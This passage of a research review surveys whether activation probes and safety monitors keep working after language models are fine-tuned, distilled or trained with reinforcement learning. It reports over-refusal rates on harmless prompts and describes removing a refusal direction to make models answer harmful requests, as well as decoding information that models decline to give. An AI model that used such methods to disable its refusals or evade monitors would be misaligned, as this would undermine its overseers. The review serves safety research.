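The threshold experiments also test whether the topic of the training data matters. Shire and Kim used small adapters to fine-tune Mistral 7B on three datasets, with the same number of examples and steps for each. After 100 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target for Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and 10.5 times its target for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

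At layer 12, the safety data also moved benign prompts further in the harmful direction than Alpaca did. The average shift had a cosine of 0.035 with the probe direction, compared with absolute values of about 0.001 for Alpaca and 0.012 for a typical random direction. Both shifts were long, so even a small cosine matters. Accounting for length, the safety data moved benign prompts about 30 times as far along the probe direction as Alpaca did. This supports Gilg's suggestion that post-training has its largest effects in the domains it targets, at least for safety. However, the experiment covers only one model, and more false alarms do not mean that a probe predicts better.

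Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning can also damage the ranking. The experiment applied small fine-tuning adapters, as well as quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, to two instruct models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Quantization hardly affected the unchanged probes, but fine-tuning with adapters lowered their AUC by a median of about 0.04, and by at least 0.05 in more than 40% of the results.

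The damage depended strongly on what the probe was for:

| Probe target | Median AUC before updates | Median change | Falls of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the prompt | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| Safe and unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

These figures cover all the updates, including quantization. The XSTest probe was the most stable, so Tsatsos's choice of training data may make reuse look easier than it is for other harmfulness probes. Probes for personal information degraded most, perhaps because two of the fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove it. Harmfulness probes degraded mainly after safety fine-tuning, which again suggests that the domain of the training data matters.

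The choice of tokens and layers could also contribute. Duan read only the final token and included layers far from the best one, whereas Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt. An average may be less sensitive to changes at the end of a prompt, where fine-tuning affects how the model is about to respond.

Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The updated models still contained the information, but in a form that the old probes' weights no longer matched. In a follow-up test, a map fitted between the original and updated models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts repaired every probe that needed it.

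Leask and Al Moubayed offer a way to make probes less dependent on a model's coordinates. They write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations:

w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀x₁₀.

If fine-tuning rotates the whole space, each xᵢ rotates with it, so the same weighted sum gives the correctly rotated probe. They found that in some cases simple transformations of the space partly explain why base-model probes do poorly on fine-tuned models, and the underlying arrangement of the activations changes less than other methods suggest.

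*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) takes the idea further by describing each input by its angles to several hundred shared examples. Rotating the whole space leaves these angles unchanged, and the description has the same number of values in any model. Probes built this way work even between models trained separately. In detecting unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts, the AUC was 0.949 within one model and 0.864 after transfer to another, using the source model whose probe had transferred best to others. Some of what these probes detect is therefore common to different models, so it is less surprising that it survives instruction tuning and distillation within a single family.

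### Reinforcement learning alone

Tsatsos had planned to include a third kind of successor, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to each base model. In the preliminary run, these models' activations were almost identical to those of their bases, with an average cosine of at least 0.9998. The safety direction's cosine was at least 0.999, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. The main study left these models out because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

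The distilled models changed far more than the reinforcement-learning models, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning leaves all representations unchanged. The reinforcement-learning models all came from one project, SimpleRL-Zoo, and XSTest's short safety questions differ greatly from the problems such models usually train on.

The effect appears larger closer to the training task. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding reward lowered the score of an unchanged base-model probe from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of the loss, for a final score of 0.792. In most of the fine-tuning results, by contrast, new probes did nearly as well as the originals or better. Either some of the information had become harder to read with any linear probe, or the probe's target had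 become less important to the model.

The set of active features can change somewhat even when the cosine is near 1. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* followed a run in which this set gradually diverged from the base model's. By the end, the features active in both models made up 72% of those active in either. With 32 features active at a time, that means about 27 stayed the same and five were replaced. A small change in the activation can make a feature close to the cut-off drop out, but may hardly affect a probe that adds up contributions from all the features.

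### Old features in new contexts

Sparse autoencoders provide another test of how much of a base model's representation survives post-training. If post-training has replaced the base model's features, an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations should reconstruct the instruct model's activations poorly.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model often reconstructs the chat model's activations well. They replaced a middle layer's activations in Mistral 7B's instruct model with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. The base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the instruct model. The base autoencoder explained only 61% of the variation in the activations,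 compared with 69% for the other, so most of what it missed mattered little for predicting the next token. These figures exclude a small fraction of unusually large activations, which transferred badly.

The result held for a small Qwen model but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. Gemma's base and instruct weights differed far more than usual, which shows that whether the result holds depends on how much a developer's post-training changes the weights.

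*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Base autoencoders left about 7 to 8 percentage points more of the variation unexplained when applied to chat models reading chat data. Most of that increase came from the change in data, and only 2 to 3 points came from the change in model. The increase was very small for the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. Those conversations might also explain why instruction tuning rotated the safety direction by only 17° in Qwen2.5 14B and 32B.

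High similarity can't be the whole explanation, because at 13 to 17% of tokens the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base autoencoders still captured much of the change at those tokens, but with different features. Only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that post-training keeps the base model's features but changes when they activate. Selecting the tokens that changed most exaggerates how common drift is, and an autoencoder may also switch between near-duplicate features with little change in meaning.

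In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues looked for base-model features that responded more to harmful instructions than to harmless ones. They ranked the features once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's, and only five of the top 64 appeared in both lists. A direction built from the chat model's list had a cosine of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction, and removing it cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. A direction built from the base model's list had a cosine of 0.34, and removing it left about 70% of answers safe.

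The comparison favours the chat model's list because the target was the chat model's refusal direction. The researchers also read the base model at a newline after the instruction and the chat model at the end of its chat format, so the format may account for some of the differences in features. Still, the low overlap suggests why a base model's refusal direction may transfer poorly, as Du and colleagues found, even when a harmfulness probe transfers well. Base models already separate many harmful requests from harmless ones, but the features that drive refusal in the chat model may respond to those requests only after post-training.

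## Harmfulness, refusal and truthfulness: which directions post-training keeps

Probes for harmful requests usually still work after post-training, but a base model's refusal direction often doesn't. Du and colleagues compared a refusal direction with a truthfulness direction in the same models and similarly found that post-training left the truthfulness direction almost unchanged but replaced most of the refusal direction.

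Du and colleagues mainly used three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3: the base model, the developer's instruct model, and a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Other groups made the supervised fine-tuned versions by training the base models on the Tulu instruction datasets, so they are not earlier stages of the instruct models. For refusal, Du and colleagues added Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen 1.5 model.

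### Truthfulness before and after post-training

The truthfulness experiments use short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The direction is the difference of means between true and false statements at the last token. For each of six datasets, Du and colleagues computed the direction from the other five and tested how accurately it classified the sixth. The results for Llama are:

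| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the instruct model, the base probe was at most 2.3 points worse than the instruct model's own probe, and it was better on three datasets. The results were similar for the fine-tuned Llama and for Mistral's instruct model. The directions from the three Llama models also had high cosine similarities with one another.

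The cities dataset has a base-instruct gap of almost 14 points, and the base probe captured all of it without retraining. Post-training therefore didn't need to create a new direction to make these statements easier to classify. It may have moved true and false statements further apart along the existing direction, or it may have only shifted their scores. A shift alone could improve classification because the probe has no offset and labels a statement true whenever its score is above zero. Shire and Kim found such shifts in harmfulness probes.

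The base direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues asked the models whether statements were true and measured P, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of steering is

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before),

which is 1 if steering makes the model certain that the statement is true. If P rises from −0.9 to 0.7, for example, the effect is 1.6/1.9, or 0.84. On the instruct Llama, the base direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90, and the instruct model's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88. The two never differed by more than 0.04 on the same dataset.

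Du and colleagues also copied activations for individual facts between the base and post-trained models. Copying from the base model to the post-trained model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations of facts while adding new ones that the base model can't use.

### Moving a refusal direction between models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a single difference-of-means direction can control refusal in chat models. Removing it from the activations greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

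Du and colleagues computed such a direction for each model from 128 harmful requests in AdvBench and 128 harmless instructions in Alpaca. They tried every layer and several tokens, and kept the direction that changed refusals most. They then applied it to 100 new prompts of each kind and counted replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused, direction added | Harmful requests refused, direction removed |
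|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | No intervention | 1% | 21% |
| | Base | 59% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | No intervention | 1% | 99% |
| | Fine-tuned | 100% | 79% |
| | Base | 85% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| | Instruct | 100% | 1% |
| | Fine-tuned | 98% | 36% |
| | Base | 8% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | No intervention | 2% | 98% |
| | Instruct | 75% | 0% |
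| | Base | 9% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, instruct | No intervention | 3% | 85% |
| | Instruct | 68% | 4% |
| | Base | 27% | 13% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect on the instruct versions of Llama and Gemma, and in Llama its cosine similarity with the post-trained models' directions was very low. Transfer works better from instruct models to base models. Du and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Kissane and colleagues used directions from instruct models to induce refusals in base models.

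Two results don't fit the view that the base direction simply fails to transfer. In Qwen, removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the instruct model's own direction did, although Du and colleagues count this as a failed transfer. Adding it to the fine-tuned Llama made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model is more inclined to refuse than the instruct model, and that DPO reduced this tendency in the instruct model. The comparison can't isolate DPO's effect, because Meta's instruct model and the fine-tuned one also learned from different data.

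The fine-tuned model's direction worked far better on Meta's instruct model than the base model's direction did, even though different groups had trained the fine-tuned and instruct models. This is some evidence that different post-training datasets can produce similar refusal directions, which the base model mostly lacks. But Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, so a shorter vector from the base model would have had less effect even if it pointed in the right direction.

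### The end of the request and the start of the reply

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared two tokens in the prompts of instruct models: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat markers that follow the request. The request is complete by the first token, but the chat markers seem to play a large part in refusal, so the researchers suspected that the two tokens carry different information.

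Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers used exceptions to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They found the centre of the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and the centre for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which centre was closer to the activations for the exceptions, which were harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused. The exceptions tended to be closer to the group with the same harmfulness at the end of the request, and to the group with the same response at the end of the prompt. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the end of the request clearly showed grouping by harmfulness.

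The harmfulness direction is the difference of means at the end of the request, and the refusal direction is the difference of means at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two.

To separate the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Judging the request harmful should produce "Certainly", while refusing should produce "No". For a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than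 trigger refusals, because a direction that only promoted negative replies would not have produced it.

The second result is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement intact. Adding the direction produced "No" on a harmful request, where the correct answer is "Certainly", so the direction may push towards "No" in both cases, whatever the model represents about harm. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao, Huang and colleagues described the effect as fairly shallow, saying that the direction promotes words that express refusal in the context.

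Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Further training that made models willing to accept harmful instructions hardly changed their harmfulness representation. The researchers studied only instruct models, so their results can't show whether the harmfulness and refusal directions were already separate after pretraining.

### A test on fifteen instruct models

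Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison of the two tokens on 15 instruct models. They looked at prompts where two models, A and B, disagree about whether to refuse. Let π_A be the AUC with which a score from A's activations separates the prompts that A refused from those it answered, and let π_B be the same for B. Their statistic is

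Π = π_A + π_B − 1.

On these prompts, B answers whatever A refuses. If both models computed the same score for each prompt, based only on its harmfulness, a score that predicted A's refusals with an AUC of 0.7 would predict B's with an AUC of 0.3, so Π would be 0. A positive Π means that each model's score follows its own decisions. For reference, the probability that the first word of the reply begins a refusal, which does follow each model's decisions, gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

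Scores from the end of the request were largely independent of each model's own decisions, while scores from the end of the prompt tracked those decisions. This supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal across many more models than the original study covered. The test could still miss a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness information at the end of the request. On Qwen2, it identified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety model. But when Mishra and colleagues used reworded prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts ranked harmfulness better than the original classifier in all 15 models. Stronger probes at the same token only matched classifiers trained on text embeddings. The representation at that token may be separate from refusal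 but contain little beyond what the wording reveals.

With the threshold set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, scores from the end of the prompt flagged 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. Part of this difference arose because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they counted refusals in unusual words as answers.

### Why harmfulness probes survive when refusal directions fail

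Tsatsos's harmfulness probes lost at most 0.015 in AUC when moved to an instruct or distilled model, which seems to conflict with the failures in Du and colleagues' table. The studies differ mainly in where the researchers read the activations and how they tested the directions. The labels don't explain the conflict, because both studies computed a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests.

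Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the request, without chat markers, which is close to where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found harmfulness. Du and colleagues took the instruct Llama's direction from the last token of the chat format, where the activations follow the decision to refuse. For the base Llama, the best direction came from the fourth-to-last token of a prompt that ended with a short plain-text label, so it was at or near the end of the request. Du and colleagues may therefore have compared a direction closer to harmfulness in the base model with one closer to refusal in the instruct model.

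Token position can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma 2 9B both directions came from the last token of the prompt and the base direction still had little effect on the instruct model. Differences between the prompts may also contribute. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that harmful requests in AdvBench end with a full stop and most Alpaca instructions don't. Punctuation alone almost perfectly separates the two datasets. Unless Du and colleagues removed it, some of the base direction may simply detect full stops, which wouldn't help induce refusals.

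The choice of test also matters, because a direction can turn a long way and still rank prompts well, as Tsatsos found. Let c be the cosine between an old direction and the current model's own. Adding the old direction pushes activations only c times as far along the model's own, as in the Olmo example. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lies along the model's own direction, removing the old one leaves a share 1 − c² of that difference. The table sets these effects beside the earlier formula for the AUC, which assumes that activations are equally spread in every direction, for a model whose own direction has an AUC of 0.99:

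| Cosine | Turn | AUC of the old direction | Push from adding it | Difference left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 35° | 0.97 | 82% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.88 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 78° | 0.68 | 20% | 96% |

After a 60° turn, the old probe still works fairly well, but removing its direction leaves three-quarters of the difference in place. Probing and removal can therefore give opposite impressions of how much the direction changed. Steering also depends on what later layers do with a direction, which a probe doesn't test. For example, Pace and colleagues could steer the final Olmo 3 model only modestly with directions from late pretraining.

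Llorente-Saguer's measurements show how far the results of reading and turning can diverge. The study took each coordinate's highest value across a prompt's tokens, then computed a difference-of-means direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table compares base and instruct models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

| Family | Turn of the direction | AUC of the old direction | AUC of the model's own direction |
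|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 |

For Gemma 3, the formula predicts an AUC of only 0.72 after a 73° turn, so the old direction did much better than it would have if activations were equally spread. But with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the old direction caught only 18% of harmful ones, compared with 75% for the new direction. If the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed as much, its old probes might also need replacing. A turn alone would not explain the gap Gilg found in that model's task preferences, because Gilg trained a new probe on each model.

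In the instruct models, the same study found that the direction based on the highest values across tokens was about 73° from the direction at the last token of the chat prompt, although both used the same labels. Some of this angle may come from using the highest values, which don't form an activation that occurs at any single token. The study also tested models whose weights other developers had edited to remove refusal. Harmful requests were as easy to detect in these models as in the instruct models, with AUCs within 0.003, so detecting them doesn't depend on an intact tendency to refuse.

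These results fit the earlier suggestion that post-training connects a distinction learned in pretraining to refusal, and they suggest that the connection forms near the start of the reply. A direct test would compute directions at both tokens in base and instruct models, using the same prompt format, and use each direction for reading and steering. Developers may be able to change the connection deliberately. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports improved safety without a loss of general ability.

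### Three ways to train refusal

Instruct models from different developers differ in both training data and method, so comparing them can't show how much the method matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tried to isolate the method's effect by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT on 16,000 Alpaca prompts and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, which combines fine-tuning with training the model to prefer one answer over another.

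The ORPO and SFT training data were not fully matched. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues used BeaverTails to build a separate set of 11,179 prompts. The ORPO models probably saw a larger share of safety prompts, which could explain some of their behaviour. Comparing the two kinds of SFT is therefore a cleaner test of the method.

In the table, the first figure is the share of adversarial harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark to which the model gave a harmful answer. The second is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that it refused.

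| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced both kinds of error in every model. In Gemma, it almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, which suggests that ordinary SFT had taught the model to react to alarming words.

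Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Every training method turned the direction away from the base model's, as Du and colleagues had found for Llama. The three methods also produced different directions, though in all three families those from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, for example, the cosine between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. Recomputing each direction from random samples of the prompts gave cosines above 0.9 in most cases, so sampling error is unlikely to explain such consistent differences.

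One reason for the difference may be that the models decide whether to refuse at different points. The Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning write out an assessment of the request before they answer, so at the end of the prompt they are about to start reasoning, while an ordinary model is about to refuse or comply. A direction computed at that point could differ even if the models all represent refusal in the same way once they decide. Computing the direction from activations at the end of the reasoning would test this.

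To find which parts of the network affect refusal, the researchers copied activations from a harmless prompt into the run on a harmful one. They measured L, the model's preference for a refusal word over a compliant one, and defined the effect as

(L after copying − L harmful) / (L harmless − L harmful).

If L is 4 for the harmful prompt, −4 for the harmless one and 2 after copying, the effect is (2 − 4)/(−4 − 4), or 0.25. A positive effect means the component normally supports refusal, and a negative one means it works against refusal.

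The components that affected refusal most depended on both the training method and the model family. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In Llama, the strongest effect after SFT came from an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). After SFT with reasoning, it came from a late feed-forward network that supported refusal (0.90), and after ORPO the effects were spread over several feed-forward networks. In Qwen, feed-forward networks had the strongest effects after all three methods. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO gave many components similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47, while SFT with reasoning produced a few effects of uneven size.

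The Gemma rankings for SFT and ORPO are unreliable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings had average correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39 with the originals, because many components had similar effects. The finding that the effects were spread out is better supported than any claim about a particular component. The results also come from models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. In two runs with matched settings, the same ORPO model gave different refusal decisions on 7% of harmless prompts.

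Steering towards refusal had different side effects in the two model families. At a strength of 10, Llama's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to 0–4%, while Gemma's stayed almost constant even at a strength of 20. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety and general ability overlap more in Llama's representations than in Gemma's. But the same strength can disturb a model more if its activations are smaller, so a fair comparison would scale the steering to each model's typical activation size.

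The effect of steering also depended on the layers chosen, and the layers that matter most for producing a refusal are not always the best ones to steer to induce it. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering the layers where the refusal direction was relatively large cut the rate of harmful answers to another set of adversarial prompts from 36% to 17%. Steering the layers with the largest effects in the copying experiment cut it only from 38% to 33%.

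### Information behind a refusal

Refusal training could also remove the information that a model declines to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested this in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) with the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 6B. They used questions that instruct models often decline, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation.

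The probes took a neutral sentence that only named the country, occupation or person and predicted the number the model would give if it answered. The researchers obtained these numbers with prompts that the models answered instead of refusing. Many of the quantities are poorly defined or impossible to measure, so the results concern the models' answers, not the true values.

For the average IQ of countries, the predictions correlated with the answers at above 0.8 in every model. For occupations, correlations in Gemma 2 9B were around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some, but they were much lower in the two smaller models. The models may have partly invented some answers in response to the prompt. Applying the probes to the prompts that had produced the answers, rather than to the neutral sentence, usually raised the correlations, often by more than 0.1.

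Shrivastava and Holtzman then trained probes on the base models' activations and answers, and applied them unchanged to the instruct models. On many questions, especially about countries, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the instruct models. They often did much worse on political figures and invented names, though probes trained on the instruct models were frequently poor there too. Post-training can therefore teach a model to withhold an answer while leaving much of the related information decodable by a probe trained on the base model.

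The probe may be detecting information that correlates with the refused answer, rather than the answer itself. For example, a model's figure for a country's average IQ could depend largely on its representation of the country's wealth, and a probe that detects wealth would then predict the figure well. Refusal training would probably not remove information about wealth, because the model would need it for many ordinary tasks.

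The researchers also asked the instruct models to compare pairs of countries or occupations, and used the answers to fit a score to each country or occupation. For some attributes, such as the average IQ in an occupation, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions was above 0.7. The researchers argue that the models actively use the information. The correlation shows only that the scores and predictions agree. Showing that the probe's direction influences the comparisons would require steering along it.

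## Correctness and difficulty probes in mathematics and coding

Deciding whether a request is harmful takes judgement, but mechanical checks can grade answers in mathematics and coding. Researchers can therefore easily label several targets for probes: whether the model will answer correctly, how hard a problem is, whether a finished program works, and whether the model is cheating on its tests. A probe can predict one of these well and another badly, even for the same problem.

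Few experiments in mathematics and coding measure the effect of post-training. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed base and instruct versions of the same models and tracked one model during reinforcement learning. Studies of cheating in code also track models during training, but most start with models that have already been post-trained. The remaining experiments compare domains, datasets or models, but not the same model before and after post-training, so they can suggest why mathematics and coding might differ from other domains but can't show what post-training changed.

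### Predicting a correct answer from the question

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne et al., 2025) tested whether a model's activations can predict, before it starts answering, if its answer will be correct. Six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. For each model, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from activations at the end of the question, subtracting the mean for questions it went on to answer incorrectly from the mean for those it answered correctly. They then applied this direction to other kinds of question.

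The text-only baseline is a regression trained on OpenAI's embeddings of the same trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
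| Plain arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The baseline was slightly better on new trivia for five of the six models, but the direction usually transferred better to other factual questions. The activations therefore contain some general information about whether the model can answer, which the embedding lacks. The direction was close to useless on GSM8K math problems.

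Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions. But the trivia direction worked well on plain arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone don't explain its trouble with GSM8K, where problems take several steps. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems. That is low for models of this kind, and suggests that the prompts, which showed three example answers, left the models little room to write out their working.

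Directions trained on a dataset's own questions predicted success on that dataset reasonably well, including for GSM8K, so the failure doesn't mean that the activations lack information about GSM8K. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly nearly orthogonal to one another, so each probably relied on cues specific to its questions. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a direction that worked well on factual questions, but training on nearly 50,000 still left the score on GSM8K near chance.

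### Comparing a model's own activations with another model's

A correctness probe may detect something private to the model, such as whether it has recalled a fact, or only that the question is hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's activations. Their main experiments used the instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

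Suppose the researchers want to predict Gemma's mistakes. They grade Gemma's answers to every question, then run the same questions through both Gemma and Llama, record each model's activations at the end of each question, and train a probe on each set to predict whether Gemma was right. If the probe on Gemma's activations has a higher AUC, those activations may contain information that Llama's don't. The researchers repeat this with each outside model, including a large text-embedding model, and compare Gemma's probe with the best of the others.

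Across all questions, probes on a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than probes on another model's activations. But this test could miss private information, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe that perfectly predicted Llama's correctness from Llama's activations would therefore also predict Gemma's correctness on about 80% of factual questions, with no information about Gemma.

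Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, much as Mishra and colleagues used disagreements about refusal. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions. If they had, the outside probe could have learned that Gemma is right whenever Llama is wrong.

On these disagreements, a model's own activations were better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The researchers express the advantage as a share of the distance between the outside probe's AUC and a perfect score:

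(own AUC − outside AUC) / (1 − outside AUC).

The typical share was about 5%. When the test also included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the distance, which implies AUCs of roughly 0.53 and 0.50. The private signal is therefore weak, at least on questions where models disagree, many of which are borderline. It first appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network and grew with depth, as expected if it came from recalling facts.

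In mathematics, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage at any depth, either on MATH (competition problems) or on GSM1K (school word problems). The outside models often did better on GSM1K, though the results there are less precise because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

To see what information the original probes used, the researchers trained new probes on only the nouns and named entities in each question. On MATH, the new probes kept about 76% of the original probes' advantage over chance, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a difficult topic. On GSM1K, they fell to chance. A word problem about a savings account can be easy or hard, depending on how its quantities relate.

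The difficulty of a mathematics problem therefore seems to depend mainly on the problem itself, so any capable model that reads the problem can represent its difficulty. Whether a model knows a minor painter's birth year depends more on its training data.

All the models that answered questions in this experiment were instruct models, and the questions didn't include coding. The same method could test the effect of post-training by using a base model as the outside model. If the base Llama's activations predicted the instruct Llama's mathematical mistakes as well as the instruct model's own activations did, post-training would have added nothing that the probe could use.

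### Errors in a reasoning trace

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) probed seven reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families while the models wrote out their reasoning. The probes were small non-linear networks that gave a score after every token, based on the strongest activations up to that point. A second classifier then used features of the scores over time, such as their trend, volatility and final level, to predict how the response would turn out.

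Mathematical errors were harder to predict than harmful responses. Without the curve features, the mathematics probes had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, while the harmfulness probes had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.97 on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Much of this difference may come from testing the mathematics probes on unfamiliar data. They were trained on a different dataset, ProcessBench, whereas the harmfulness probes were trained on other examples from the same collection as WildGuardTest. On Aegis, a safety dataset they were not trained on, the harmfulness probes had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.88.

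The curve features raised the AUC within each mathematics dataset, by 0.20 on GSM8K and 0.06 on MATH. When the researchers trained the second classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, it did not improve on the plain probe for any of the five Qwen and Llama models. It improved on the plain probe for the two Gemma models on GSM8K, by 0.24 and 0.57, but their plain probes had been the weakest there.

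Chrabąszcz and colleagues report a correlation of −0.93 between the improvement on GSM8K and the plain probe's score. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the improvement is the new score minus the plain probe's score, so a low plain score tends to produce a large improvement even if the two scores are unrelated.

The mathematics classifier performed nearly at its best with only the first 5% of the reasoning, while predictions of harmful responses improved as the model wrote more. If the mathematics classifier were detecting mistakes as they happened, its performance should also have improved with more text. It may instead depend mostly on the difficulty of the problem, which is already apparent from the question.

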